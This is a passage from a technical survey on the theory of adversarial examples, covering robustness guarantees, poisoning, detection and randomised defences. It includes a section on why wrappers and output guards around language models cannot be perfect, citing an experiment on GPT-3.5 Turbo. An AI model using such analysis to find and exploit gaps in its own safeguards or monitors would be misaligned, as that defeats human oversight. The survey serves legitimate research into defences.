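*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* comes closest to directly testing what better training can achieve. It examines sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. This kind of training might remove adversarial bugs, because the loss around them is unusually sharp.

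With a budget of 1/255, the method raised accuracy under attack from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent, and the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent. At 5/255, accuracy under attack was 0.7 per cent with or without the method. The average ℓ2 change needed to alter the predictive patterns was also the same with or without it, at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. So training that only smooths out accidental irregularities protected the network against the weakest attacks, while robustness at larger budgets required a network that uses different patterns.

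If perturbations contain predictive patterns, attackers could also use them to corrupt training data. Nakkiran points out that someone who can alter training images could add a faint pattern from the next class to each one and leave the labels correct. He reasons from the figures of Ilyas and colleagues that changes of ℓ2 length 0.5 would make a network trained on CIFAR-10 assign 43.7 per cent of new images to the wrong class the attacker intended. The network might classify a cat as a bird, for example.

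Superposition would make robustness depend partly on network size. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one, so a robust network of the same size has to give up some of that capacity. A wider network could store the same features with less overlap, but ordinary training might use the added width to store more features instead.

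## Whether the arguments need small perturbations

Most of the arguments so far limit the attacker to changes of length ε or less. Changing that limit or the measure of length can make an argument much stronger or weaker, and can turn a robust classifier into a fragile one.

### Why the cube theorem is weak for ℓ∞ changes

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives the same formula for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, because its proof finds a change of ℓ2 length at most ε, which cannot alter any single value by more than ε. But realistic budgets differ between the two norms. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and the same change to a larger image gives a greater length. An ℓ∞ budget has to stay below 0.5 for images of any size, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey.

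Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so that the peak density U is 2. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, the theorem guarantees that more than 99.99 per cent of at least one class is misclassified or vulnerable. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the simple formula is vacuous. Shafahi and colleagues also give a sharper version. For a label that covers half of the cube, it is

1 − U · (1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε))

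where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. This guarantees only 6.3 per cent at 8/255. Even at 0.5, it guarantees only 79 per cent.

A better proof could not strengthen the guarantee much, because some classifiers are this robust. Suppose the two classes differ only in whether the first value of the image is above or below 0.5. A classifier that checks this value is perfect, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can fool it only when the first value is within 0.031 of 0.5. This is true of 6.3 per cent of images. If the classes differ in average brightness instead, the same attacker can fool a perfect classifier on almost every image, because shifting every value by 0.031 moves the average by six times its standard deviation. The theorem has to hold for both tasks, so it cannot guarantee adversarial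 examples for more than 6.3 per cent of images.

The guarantee improves when there are many classes, rising to about 23 per cent at 8/255 if a thousand classes each fill a thousandth of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues also find much stronger ℓ∞ guarantees on the sphere, but much of this difference comes from scale. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, a typical coordinate is about 0.03, so a budget of 0.1 is three times that size.

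### Changing only a few values

An attacker might instead change a few values by any amount. For an attacker who can change up to k of an image's n values, Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random member of a class is misclassified or vulnerable with probability at least

1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n)

again for a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. With U = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is enough for a 99 per cent guarantee. That is 4 per cent of the values. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.6 per cent is enough.

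This version depends on U as heavily as the others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured a rate of 0.80 for the average class of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, which makes U at least exp(0.80n). With U that large, the formula is vacuous until the attacker changes 89 per cent of the values. At 48 by 48 pixels the rate is 1.34, and the formula is vacuous even if the attacker replaces the whole image.

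### The robust feature can become the fragile one

The trade-off argument also depends on the size of the perturbation. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can reverse the correlation of all 10,000 weak features with the label, but not that of the strong feature x₁, which is always 1 or −1.

Now suppose the attacker has an ℓ2 budget just above 1. They can use all of it on x₁ and flip its sign, so a classifier that uses only x₁ has zero robust accuracy. Spreading the same budget over the weak features moves each by only about 0.01, so the averaging classifier is still right 97.7 per cent of the time. Under this attack, the averaging classifier is more robust than the x₁ classifier as well as more accurate.

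The trade-off in this task depends on both the data and the perturbation set. The feature argument also depends on both, because Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by what a particular attacker can reverse. Some results about learning, such as Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound on the number of training examples, do not depend on the perturbation set.

### Sequences of independent symbols

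The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues also applies to sequences of n independent symbols under Hamming distance. The symbols can come from any alphabet, and each position can have its own probabilities.

The proof uses McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality. If changing one symbol in a sequence of n symbols changes a function's value by at most 1, the chance that the function falls b or more below its average is at most exp(−2b²/n). The same bound applies to the chance that it rises b or more above its average. For 1,000 symbols and a classifier that is wrong on 1 per cent of sequences, the argument has three steps.

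1. Let the function be the number of changes needed to reach the nearest error. Changing one symbol changes this number by at most 1.
2. The number is zero on the 1 per cent of sequences that are already errors. If its average is a, the inequality requires 0.01 ≤ exp(−2a²/1000), so a is at most 48.
3. The chance that the number is 48 or more above its average is at most about 1 per cent. So about 96 changes are enough to reach an error from 99 per cent of sequences.

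The limit of 96 is not far from the best possible. Suppose the symbols are fair coin flips and the classifier is wrong only on sequences with at most 463 heads, which are about 1 per cent of all sequences. Then 99 per cent of sequences can be turned into an error with at most 74 changes, and some of them need all 74.

The number of changes grows only with the square root of the sequence's length. For a million symbols, it is about 3,035, or 0.3 per cent.

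Text is a sequence of symbols, but its words are not independent. As an extreme case of dependence, suppose every symbol in a sequence copies the first, so that half of all sequences are a thousand zeros and the other half are a thousand ones. A classifier that is wrong on every sequence of ones errs half the time, yet an attacker needs 1,000 changes to get from a sequence of zeros to an error. Real text lies somewhere between this case and full independence. Independence is not necessary for concentration, since Mahloujifar and colleagues also list the orderings of n objects as a concentrated space, and the positions in an ordering depend on one another. But the theorem gives no figure for text until someone shows how concentrated text is.

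Even if the figure of 96 held for text, replacing 96 words in 1,000 would rewrite about a tenth of the document, which is different from a faint change to a photograph. Adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. The theorem allows for such changes in meaning because it uses the error-region definition, so the nearest error might be no use to the attacker. For example, a spammer could end up with a harmless message that the filter wrongly blocks.

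The independence assumption is more realistic for training sets, whose examples theorists usually treat as independent draws. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same inequality to an attacker who replaces training examples with other, correctly labelled ones. Suppose a deterministic learning method produces a bad classifier from 1 per cent of training sets of 50,000 examples. An attacker who sees the whole set can raise that share to 99 per cent by replacing at most 679 examples, or 1.4 per cent of the set. The theorem shows only that suitable replacements exist, and finding them could take an impractical amount of computing.

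### Small changes that should alter the answer

A classifier can also fail by keeping the same label for an input after a change that alters the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. The extreme case is a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label.

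A less extreme case uses the two spheres in 500 dimensions. Jacobsen and colleagues considered a classifier that measures an input's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and enlarge only the ignored coordinates until the point is on the outer sphere, so the classifier's answer stays the same and is now wrong. The change has length 0.70 for a typical point.

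They also tested the problem on MNIST digits. For each image, a program slightly rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits to find a close match, then altered the original to look more like that match. One version could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the usual ℓ∞ limit for MNIST. The other could change a few pixels by any amount, and changed 26 of the 784 on average. Forty people then labelled the results.

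People's most common answer differed from the original digit for 21 of 100 images in the ℓ∞ version and 55 of 100 in the sparse version. The ℓ∞ budget was nonetheless too small to make any two collected images of different classes identical, as was also true for the invalid CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

Jacobsen and colleagues then took the images on which people had changed their answers and compared the new answers with those of six networks. In the ℓ∞ version, five networks, including the ordinary one, never agreed with the people, and the sixth agreed on one image (5 per cent). This result therefore does not show that robust training causes the problem. In the sparse version, the ordinary network agreed with people on 54 per cent of images and a network built to resist sparse changes agreed on 38 per cent. This is some evidence that resistance to sparse changes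 makes a network ignore meaningful ones, but the gap is about nine images, and another robust network did slightly better than the ordinary one.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) provided stronger evidence in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They attacked networks that were mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label under any perturbation up to a set size. Some perturbations within that size made human labellers see a different class, but the networks kept the original label, as guaranteed, and were therefore wrong. The researchers attribute such classifiers to overly robust features in standard datasets, which predict the label but stay the same even after a change that should alter it.

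A smaller budget would reduce the problem, but no single budget suits every change. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, removing the tennis ball from a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry took a change of ℓ2 length 23.2, while an almost invisible change to the same photograph had a length of 24.3. A classifier that keeps its answer for every change up to length 24.3 must also keep it when the ball disappears.

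Robust accuracy always counts the original label as correct, so it rewards a classifier for keeping that label even when a perturbation has changed the true one. A high score therefore shows that the classifier's answers are stable, which is good only where the true label is stable too.

### Attackers who can make large changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. They argue that most papers proposing defences against small changes had studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. The exception was some work on spam and malware, which gave realistic reasons for the limits it set on attackers.

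One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to avoid software that recognises the broadcast. The stream can be visibly cropped or filmed from a television screen, because viewers will put up with the changes to see the match. The attacker has to preserve the content, and a limit on the change to each pixel does not describe that requirement.

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they are allowed to submit. The last column of the table shows how the geometric theorems apply to each type.

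| What the attacker can submit | Example | Do the geometric theorems matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with an unnoticeable change | A photograph with invisible noise | Yes, if the distance matches what people notice and the theorem's assumptions hold |
| A given input with its content preserved | An illegal stream of a boxing match | Partly, since the attacker can also make much larger changes |
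| Anything that does not look suspicious | A voicemail that triggers a voice assistant | No, one unsuspicious error is enough |
| Anything with the required content or function | Malicious software that still works | No, one working file that the detector misses is enough |
| Anything at all | A command to a voice assistant with nobody listening | No, one error is enough |

The geometric theorems limit how far a typical input can be from an error. That distance does not matter to an attacker who can submit anything, because such an attacker does not start from a typical input. If a classifier errs on one input in ten million, the attacker needs to find only one of those errors, even if it is nothing like an ordinary input. The error must also be useful, and a detector that wrongly blocks some legitimate files but never misses a malicious one has no errors the attacker can use. Making errors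 rarer can make them harder to find, but this stops the attacker completely only when no useful errors remain.

The theorems can also fail for attackers who can change inputs only in certain directions. Their proofs assume that the attacker can move in every direction, but the attacker in the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues could only add keywords. In the coin-flip example, if the errors are the sequences with at most 463 heads, the space is as concentrated as before, but an attacker who can only turn tails into heads can never reach an error from a sequence outside that set, even with an unlimited budget.

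### Wrappers around a language model

Language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, have prompted impossibility claims that do not involve small changes at all. One concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. In Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, the wrapper's job is to turn unsafe prompts into safe ones. A function f gives each prompt a score for how harmful the model's response would be, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The theorem assumes that:

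- the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and contains both safe prompts and prompts with scores above τ;
- the score f is continuous, so it does not jump between neighbouring prompts;
- the wrapper D is also continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- D leaves every safe prompt exactly as it is.

Under these conditions, no wrapper can bring every prompt's score below τ. The proof looks at the edge of the safe region.

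1. Because D is continuous, the set of prompts it leaves unchanged includes its own edge. If D leaves a series of prompts unchanged and they approach some prompt z, it leaves z unchanged too.
2. The safe region does not include all of its edge. In a connected space, a region that contains some but not all of the points must have an edge, and f is continuous, so a prompt just reached from the safe side has a score of τ.
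3. Such an edge prompt z is the limit of safe prompts, which D leaves unchanged. So D leaves z unchanged as well, and its score stays at τ.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the dispute is probably about the assumptions and the strength of the conclusion.

The conclusion is weak on its own. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the score of x is x, and the threshold τ is 0.5. A wrapper could leave x alone up to 0.5 and replace any larger x with 1 − x. This wrapper is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and makes every prompt safe except 0.5, whose score is exactly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this failure is harmless if a response at the threshold is harmless.

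The argument also depends on the rule that safe prompts must stay exactly the same. A continuous wrapper that replaces every number above 0.49 with 0.49 makes all prompts safe and changes safe prompts by less than 0.01.

A stronger theorem shows that some prompts stay clearly unsafe if the score also rises faster than ℓ(K + 1) just outside the safe region. K is the largest factor by which the wrapper stretches the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes along the wrapper's moves. This condition tends to hold when the wrapper moves prompts in directions that hardly reduce the harm, but it fails when the wrapper moves them in the direction where the score changes fastest.

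Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with a map of 82 kinds of prompt. To meet the theorem's condition, they built a wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that reduces harm. The theorem predicted that three kinds would stay unsafe, and all three did. Wrappers that could jump far enough left no unsafe prompts on the map. The experiment fits the theorem but does not show that practical wrappers meet its conditions.

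Continuity and connectedness are the least realistic assumptions. Text consists of separate strings with nothing in between, so the space of real prompts is not connected. Bhatt and colleagues reply that scores observed on a finite set of prompts can always be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. The theorem then applies in the larger space, but the prompt that the wrapper fails to fix might be one that nobody could type, because it lies between real prompts.

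They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which needs no continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe, it must map at least two different prompts to the same prompt, because each unsafe prompt becomes a safe one that the wrapper also maps to itself. This loses information, but a designer would want that from a filter that replaces every harmful request with a harmless one. Perfect wrappers are therefore possible in this setting.

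The theorem doesn't cover many real safeguards. A blocklist, or a classifier that refuses some prompts and passes others, changes its behaviour abruptly at the boundary between them. Bhatt and colleagues exclude these, along with safety training, output filters and human review.

### Guards that check the output

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, derive a different impossibility result without using continuity or distance. They consider a guard that reads a language model's output and either blocks or passes it, and they assume that the model can produce any finite string. A policy is the set of forbidden strings, and it is decidable if some algorithm can determine in finite time whether any given string is forbidden. They prove that an error-free guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

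A guard with no errors exists exactly when some algorithm can decide the policy, because that algorithm can serve as the guard. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not. A perfect guard for the second policy could solve the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program eventually stops. To test a program, one would remove any file deletions, add one at the end, and check whether the guard blocks it. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program.

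If a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted strings. This is true of both trained networks and handwritten rules. It does not set a minimum error rate, however, because the guard's errors could all be on strings that the model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues also describe cases where perfect enforcement is possible. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many forbidden strings, and a guard could in principle store them all. A monitor that watches a running program and can stop each action can also enforce a ban on specific actions exactly, because it does not have to predict what the program will do.

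## Whether a fixed learned defender is at a structural disadvantage

In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the designer commits to one classifier before the attacker moves. A fixed defender is a classifier that stays the same while the attacker searches it for errors. Most deployed classifiers are fixed, because their designers freeze them after training and testing. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued without experiments that designers will have to give up this practice, because any fixed model becomes a "sitting duck" once an attacker finds a weak point. Whether he is right depends on how much of the attacker's advantage comes from the classifier being fixed.

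### Limits that a new classifier cannot remove

The geometric theorems make no assumption about which classifier the designer picks. Where the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies, replacing the classifier every hour would only give the designer another vulnerable one. The theorem therefore sets a limit on classification and does not measure how much a defender loses by keeping the same classifier.

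Some attacks don't depend on the classifier, so hiding it or replacing it daily would not help the defender. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. Schmidt and colleagues also used such an attack, with one fixed change for each class, to prove a lower limit on training data.

In the geometric theorems, the adversarial perturbation depends on the position of the decision boundary, so a designer might try to hide the boundary by picking a classifier at random for each input. The proof for the sphere extends to this case, but gives a weaker result. For each label, take the region where the randomised classifier outputs that label more than half the time. These regions cannot overlap, so at least one covers at most half of the sphere. Outside that region, the classifier outputs some other label at least half the time, and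 by the isoperimetric inequality nearly every member of the class with that region's label is close to such a point. With 1,000 dimensions, a perturbation budget of 0.1 and a class spread evenly over the sphere, an attacker can make the randomised classifier err at least half the time on 99.6 per cent of the class, so randomness can at best halve the attacker's success rate on those inputs.

Replacing the classifier works better against perturbations that exploit one particular network than against ordinary ones. By Nakkiran's measurements, switching to another network would defeat almost all of the perturbations he designed to fool a single network, and about half of the ordinary ones at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

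### What the attacker gains from a target that stays the same

Suppose each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the classifier, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

The attacker's chance of at least one success is 9.5 per cent after 1,000 tries, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 95 per cent after 30,000. The formula doesn't require a fixed classifier, so these chances would be the same if the designer replaced the classifier after every try with another that had the same error rate.

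After the attacker's first success, a fixed classifier does worse than one that changes completely after each try, because the attacker can use the same error again. Over a million tries, the attacker needs about 10,000 to find an error in the fixed classifier and then succeeds on nearly all of the remaining 990,000. Against the changing classifier, the attacker would succeed about 100 times.

Goodfellow considered a similar case, in which a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2 per cent error rate makes its first mistake after about 50 ordinary test images. An attacker who repeats that image for the rest of a 10,000-image session pushes the error rate to 99.5 per cent. To keep the error rate under this attack at 5 per cent, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000, but even the best ordinary networks misclassify about 1 CIFAR-10 image in 200. Adversarial training does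 not help, because it usually raises the ordinary error rate. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has to search longer, by a factor roughly equal to the number of labels.

Real tries are often not independent. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating a failed input does not help the attacker, and slightly altered copies may fail for the same reason as the original. The 1 in 10,000 might also describe doubt about the classifier rather than luck on each try. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a detector has any usable flaw, a million tries cannot raise the attacker's chance of success above 1 in 10,000. Dependence can also favour the attacker, who may learn from each failure and choose a better next try.

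The risk of being caught matters even more. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder tries to enter a guarded building by wearing glasses with a pattern meant to fool its face-recognition camera. Each failed attempt risks arrest. If a failure has a 1 per cent chance of ending the attack, an attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance per try succeeds before being caught only about 1 per cent of the time, however many tries they are willing to make. But if the software is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy, search for a working pattern at home and come to the building once.

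In his other example, a detector of faked images, failed attempts have almost no consequences for the attacker, who can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and keep the one that passes. Any fake that damages the targeted politician will do, and passing the detector makes it more believable than if there were no detector.

A designer can slow an attacker down without changing the classifier, for example by limiting each account to ten tries a day. At that rate, 10,000 tries take almost three years, unless the attacker opens more accounts.

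Goodfellow described a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer when one repeats, to show that a changing defender can do something no fixed one can. An attacker who keeps reusing a known mistake then achieves an error rate no higher than the ordinary one. However, the classifier also refuses legitimate repeats, such as the same email sent by one person to two others. An exact comparison would also miss small variations on a known mistake. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier could collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and use each once, for an error rate of 100 per cent.

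Goodfellow hoped that a classifier could change unpredictably enough for a stolen copy to go out of date. He saw two obstacles. First, the decision boundary has to stay near the correct one, so the classifier has little room to be unpredictable close to it. Second, designers cannot yet verify in advance that a classifier will keep working if it continues to train, which is why they freeze classifiers.

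### Declining to answer

A classifier with a "don't know" region could reject inputs that seem adversarial, but Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can then push ordinary images into that region. The harm depends on the use. A spam filter can treat a rejected message as spam, but a self-driving car still has to read road signs.

Even if rejection is free, it helps less than it seems to. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls a detector robust on an input if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. From any such detector, he builds a classifier that never rejects and is at least as robust at half the budget:

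1. If the detector gives the input a label, the classifier uses that label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for a point that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that point.

If an attacker has moved a photograph by at most ε/2, the original lies within ε/2 of the altered one. The detector accepts the original, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

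Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. Its standard accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy, because it also rejects ordinary inputs close to the boundary.

Limits on robust classifiers therefore also apply to detectors, at twice the budget. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues with η = 0.03, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust to changes of 0.06, so no detector can be both very accurate and robust to changes of 0.12. (Tramèr writes half the budget here, but his theorem gives double.) The data requirement of Schmidt and colleagues also applies to detectors.

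The search in step 2 is too slow for a neural network, so this construction can't turn a good detector into a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power. He uses the result to check the claims made for detectors. For example, a detector with 90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90 per cent at 4/255, when the best known classifier without extra data had about 79 per cent. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known, and later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

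Because the construction is slow, the equivalence does not rule out a fast detector for tasks where robust classifiers exist but are too hard to compute or learn, such as those of Bubeck and colleagues.

### Rejecting after the attack has arrived

Tramèr's detector is still a fixed defender because it sets its rejection rule before the attacker chooses inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the defender sees the whole unlabeled test batch, including the attacked inputs, before it classifies or rejects any of them. The attacker knows the classifier, the training data and the defender's method, and can replace any number of test inputs with anything, not only with slightly changed versions.

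The defender has to examine the whole batch because an attacker who knows one input that the classifier gets wrong can fill the batch with copies of it. Each copy may look normal on its own, leaving only the repetition as evidence of an attack.

The method starts from a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples.

1. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share e of the batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
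2. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and go back to step 1.
3. If there is none, stop and let h label what remains.

The true rule is assumed to be in the class, and it agrees with h on all the training examples. If h still mislabeled more than a share e of the batch, not counting rejected inputs, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind sought in step 1, and the method would not have stopped. So when the method stops, these errors make up at most a share e of the batch. The method never rejects a training example, and unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution, so it rejects few of them. Each round rejects more than a share e of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/e rounds.

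With n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension v, both the share of errors and the share of natural inputs rejected are, with high probability, at most about

√( (2v/n) · log₂(2n) )

For v = 10 and n = 60,000, this is 7.5 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(v/n) is unavoidable, and that the defender needs many test inputs as well as many training examples.

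This is the strongest guarantee against unrestricted attackers, but it has a price.

- The defender must answer in batches, or accept that it can only flag mistakes afterwards.
- Like Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound, this one is vacuous for modern image networks.
- If labels are unreliable, so that even the best rule errs at a rate r, no method can guarantee fewer errors and rejections than the order of √r. For r of 1 per cent, that is about 10 per cent, up to a constant.
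- People whose inputs differ from the training data may face many rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where this would be unfair, and give the example of face classifiers trained mostly on light-skinned faces.

The guarantee also limits only the share of errors. In the example, 4,500 of 60,000 attacked inputs could still get through. This limit would hinder a spammer who profits from volume, but not an attacker who needs only one malicious file to pass.

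### Choosing at random

A defender can also choose a classifier at random, so that the attacker doesn't know exactly which one will answer. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that the best randomised classifier has the same error on unperturbed inputs as the best deterministic one. Under attack, however, randomising can reduce error, as in Dai and colleagues' example of the cat, the dog and the frog.

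*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) gives a general condition under which randomizing helps against an attacker who knows the method and its probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If several classifiers have the same worst-case loss and no single input causes that loss for all of them, then picking among them at random has a lower worst-case loss than using any one of them.

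For two classifiers, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives the exact condition. Suppose attackers can fool classifier A on 40 per cent of inputs and classifier B on 45 per cent, and the defender tosses a coin to choose between them. The useful inputs are those on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. If these make up 15 per cent of all inputs, the coin toss lowers the error to 35 per cent:

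(40 + 45)/2 − 15/2 = 35

If they make up only 3 per cent, the error is 41 per cent, which is worse than using A alone. Randomising helps exactly when this share is larger than the difference between the two error rates, which is 5 points here. Networks trained on the same data tend to have the same weaknesses, so this share may be small in practice.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, modeled attack and defense as a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs and so changes one only when doing so helps. They proved that the game has no equilibrium between deterministic players, so whatever deterministic choices the two sides make, at least one would do better to change. When the attacker moves inputs near the boundary just across it, few positive inputs remain in the strip on the positive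 side. The defender then does better to relabel that strip as negative, which changes the attacker's best response, and the cycle continues. Pinot and colleagues also proved that for every deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better against the worst attack.

The lack of an equilibrium depends on the small penalty for changing inputs. Without that penalty, the attacker can push everything towards the boundary. In Pinot and colleagues' example with two bell curves, the original boundary then remains the defender's best choice, and the game has an equilibrium.

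The experiments are less encouraging than the theorems. Pinot and colleagues reported 55 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a random mixture, against 42 per cent for adversarial training. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) then showed that the usual way of testing such mixtures overstates their robustness. Under an attack designed for them, randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. Shafahi and colleagues' list of broken defences includes two more that relied on randomness.

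Randomness can also help the attacker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, considered an attacker who resubmits the same input until one attempt succeeds. If a randomised classifier is right about that input with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. For p = 0.99 and 100 attempts, this is 37 per cent. If the designer instead draws the random numbers once and keeps them, the classifier gives the same answer every time, and the chance that this answer is right is still 99 per cent.

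In tests of randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a vote among noisy copies of an input, the version that drew fresh noise each time lost accuracy as the attacker resubmitted the same input, while the version with fixed noise did not. Under a single white-box attack, in which the attacker can see inside the network, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five copies. The noise helped by averaging over nearby inputs, and its unpredictability added little.

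Another defence, which adds noise to an image and uses an image generator to remove it, kept 67 per cent robust accuracy with one fixed noise pattern and 88 per cent with fresh noise. Cycling through only three fixed patterns did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. The 21-point difference might reflect a real benefit of varying the noise or an attack that handled the variation badly.

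*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports their view by proving that a designer can fix a large enough set of random draws in advance and, with high probability, get a deterministic classifier whose error under attack is closely related to that of the randomised one. This is compatible with the results in favour of randomising, because closely related errors can still differ by the modest gains in the examples above.

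The two sides are partly describing different attackers. A randomized defence that cuts an attack's success rate from 100 to 50 per cent greatly helps a defender who counts errors over many inputs. It barely helps against an attacker who needs one success and can retry freely, since ten independent attempts give a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success.

A deterministic classifier is also easier for its owner to test. Lucas and colleagues describe a brute-force search for errors around an input that is much simpler when the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input.

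### Learning from the inputs under attack

A defender can wait to see the test inputs before choosing a classifier, instead of rejecting suspicious ones. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021), the attacker alters both the training examples and the test inputs, and the learner sees both sets but has labels only for the training examples. The learner then picks any classifier that is correct and robust on the training examples and gives every point in a test input's neighbourhood the same label.

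A one-dimensional example shows how the test inputs help. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. The training cats all lie at or below 3 and the training dogs at or above 7, so any boundary from 4 to 6 is at least 1 away from the training points. The test inputs are at 4.2, 4.6 and 6.8. Within that range, only boundaries from 5.6 to 5.8 are also at least 1 away from the test inputs, so the learner chooses one of these and labels the first two test inputs as cats.

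The paper's main guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class labels every input correctly and gives the same label to any other input that the attacker could change into the same altered input. If the attacker can make changes of length up to ε, this classifier must be perfectly robust to changes of length up to 2ε, the same separation that Pal and colleagues needed for their existence theorem. A second theorem covers tasks where no classifier is perfect.

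The drawbacks resemble those of rejecting in batches. The defender has to wait and retrain for every batch, and the guarantee covers only that batch. The method also depends on a training step that finds a classifier meeting all the conditions, which nobody knows how to do reliably for neural networks.

### Attackers with limited computing power

The theorems that prove adversarial examples exist assume the attacker has unlimited time to find them. Shafahi and colleagues mention that a classifier might still be safe in practice if adversarial examples are too hard to compute.

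For inputs made of independent parts, this escape is mostly closed. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in 2019 that a fast algorithm can find nearby errors if the error rate is not too small, roughly above 1/√n for inputs with n parts. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed that restriction. If the errors have probability at least q, a fast algorithm can turn all but a share s of inputs into errors by changing at most the order of

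√( n · ln(1/(qs)) )

parts. Up to a constant, this is as few as the existence theorem promises. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/q and 1/s, so it becomes impractical if errors are extraordinarily rare.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can draw typical inputs and check whether any given input is an error. It also assumes that the parts of an input are independent, which is not true of photographs or text. Etesami and colleagues extend it to sequences in which each part depends on the earlier ones, but the attacker must intervene while the sequence is being produced, so that later parts adapt to the change. The extension therefore does not cover an attacker who edits a finished document.

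The same result affects defenders that keep learning. Mahloujifar and colleagues had proved only that suitable replacements exist for an attacker who replaces a small share of the training examples. Etesami and colleagues show that an algorithm can find such replacements in polynomial time, with correct labels, while changing a number of examples of the same order. In practice, each check would mean training a classifier on the altered data, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Still, a defender that learns from whatever users submit is exposed to attacks through those submissions, and a frozen one is not.

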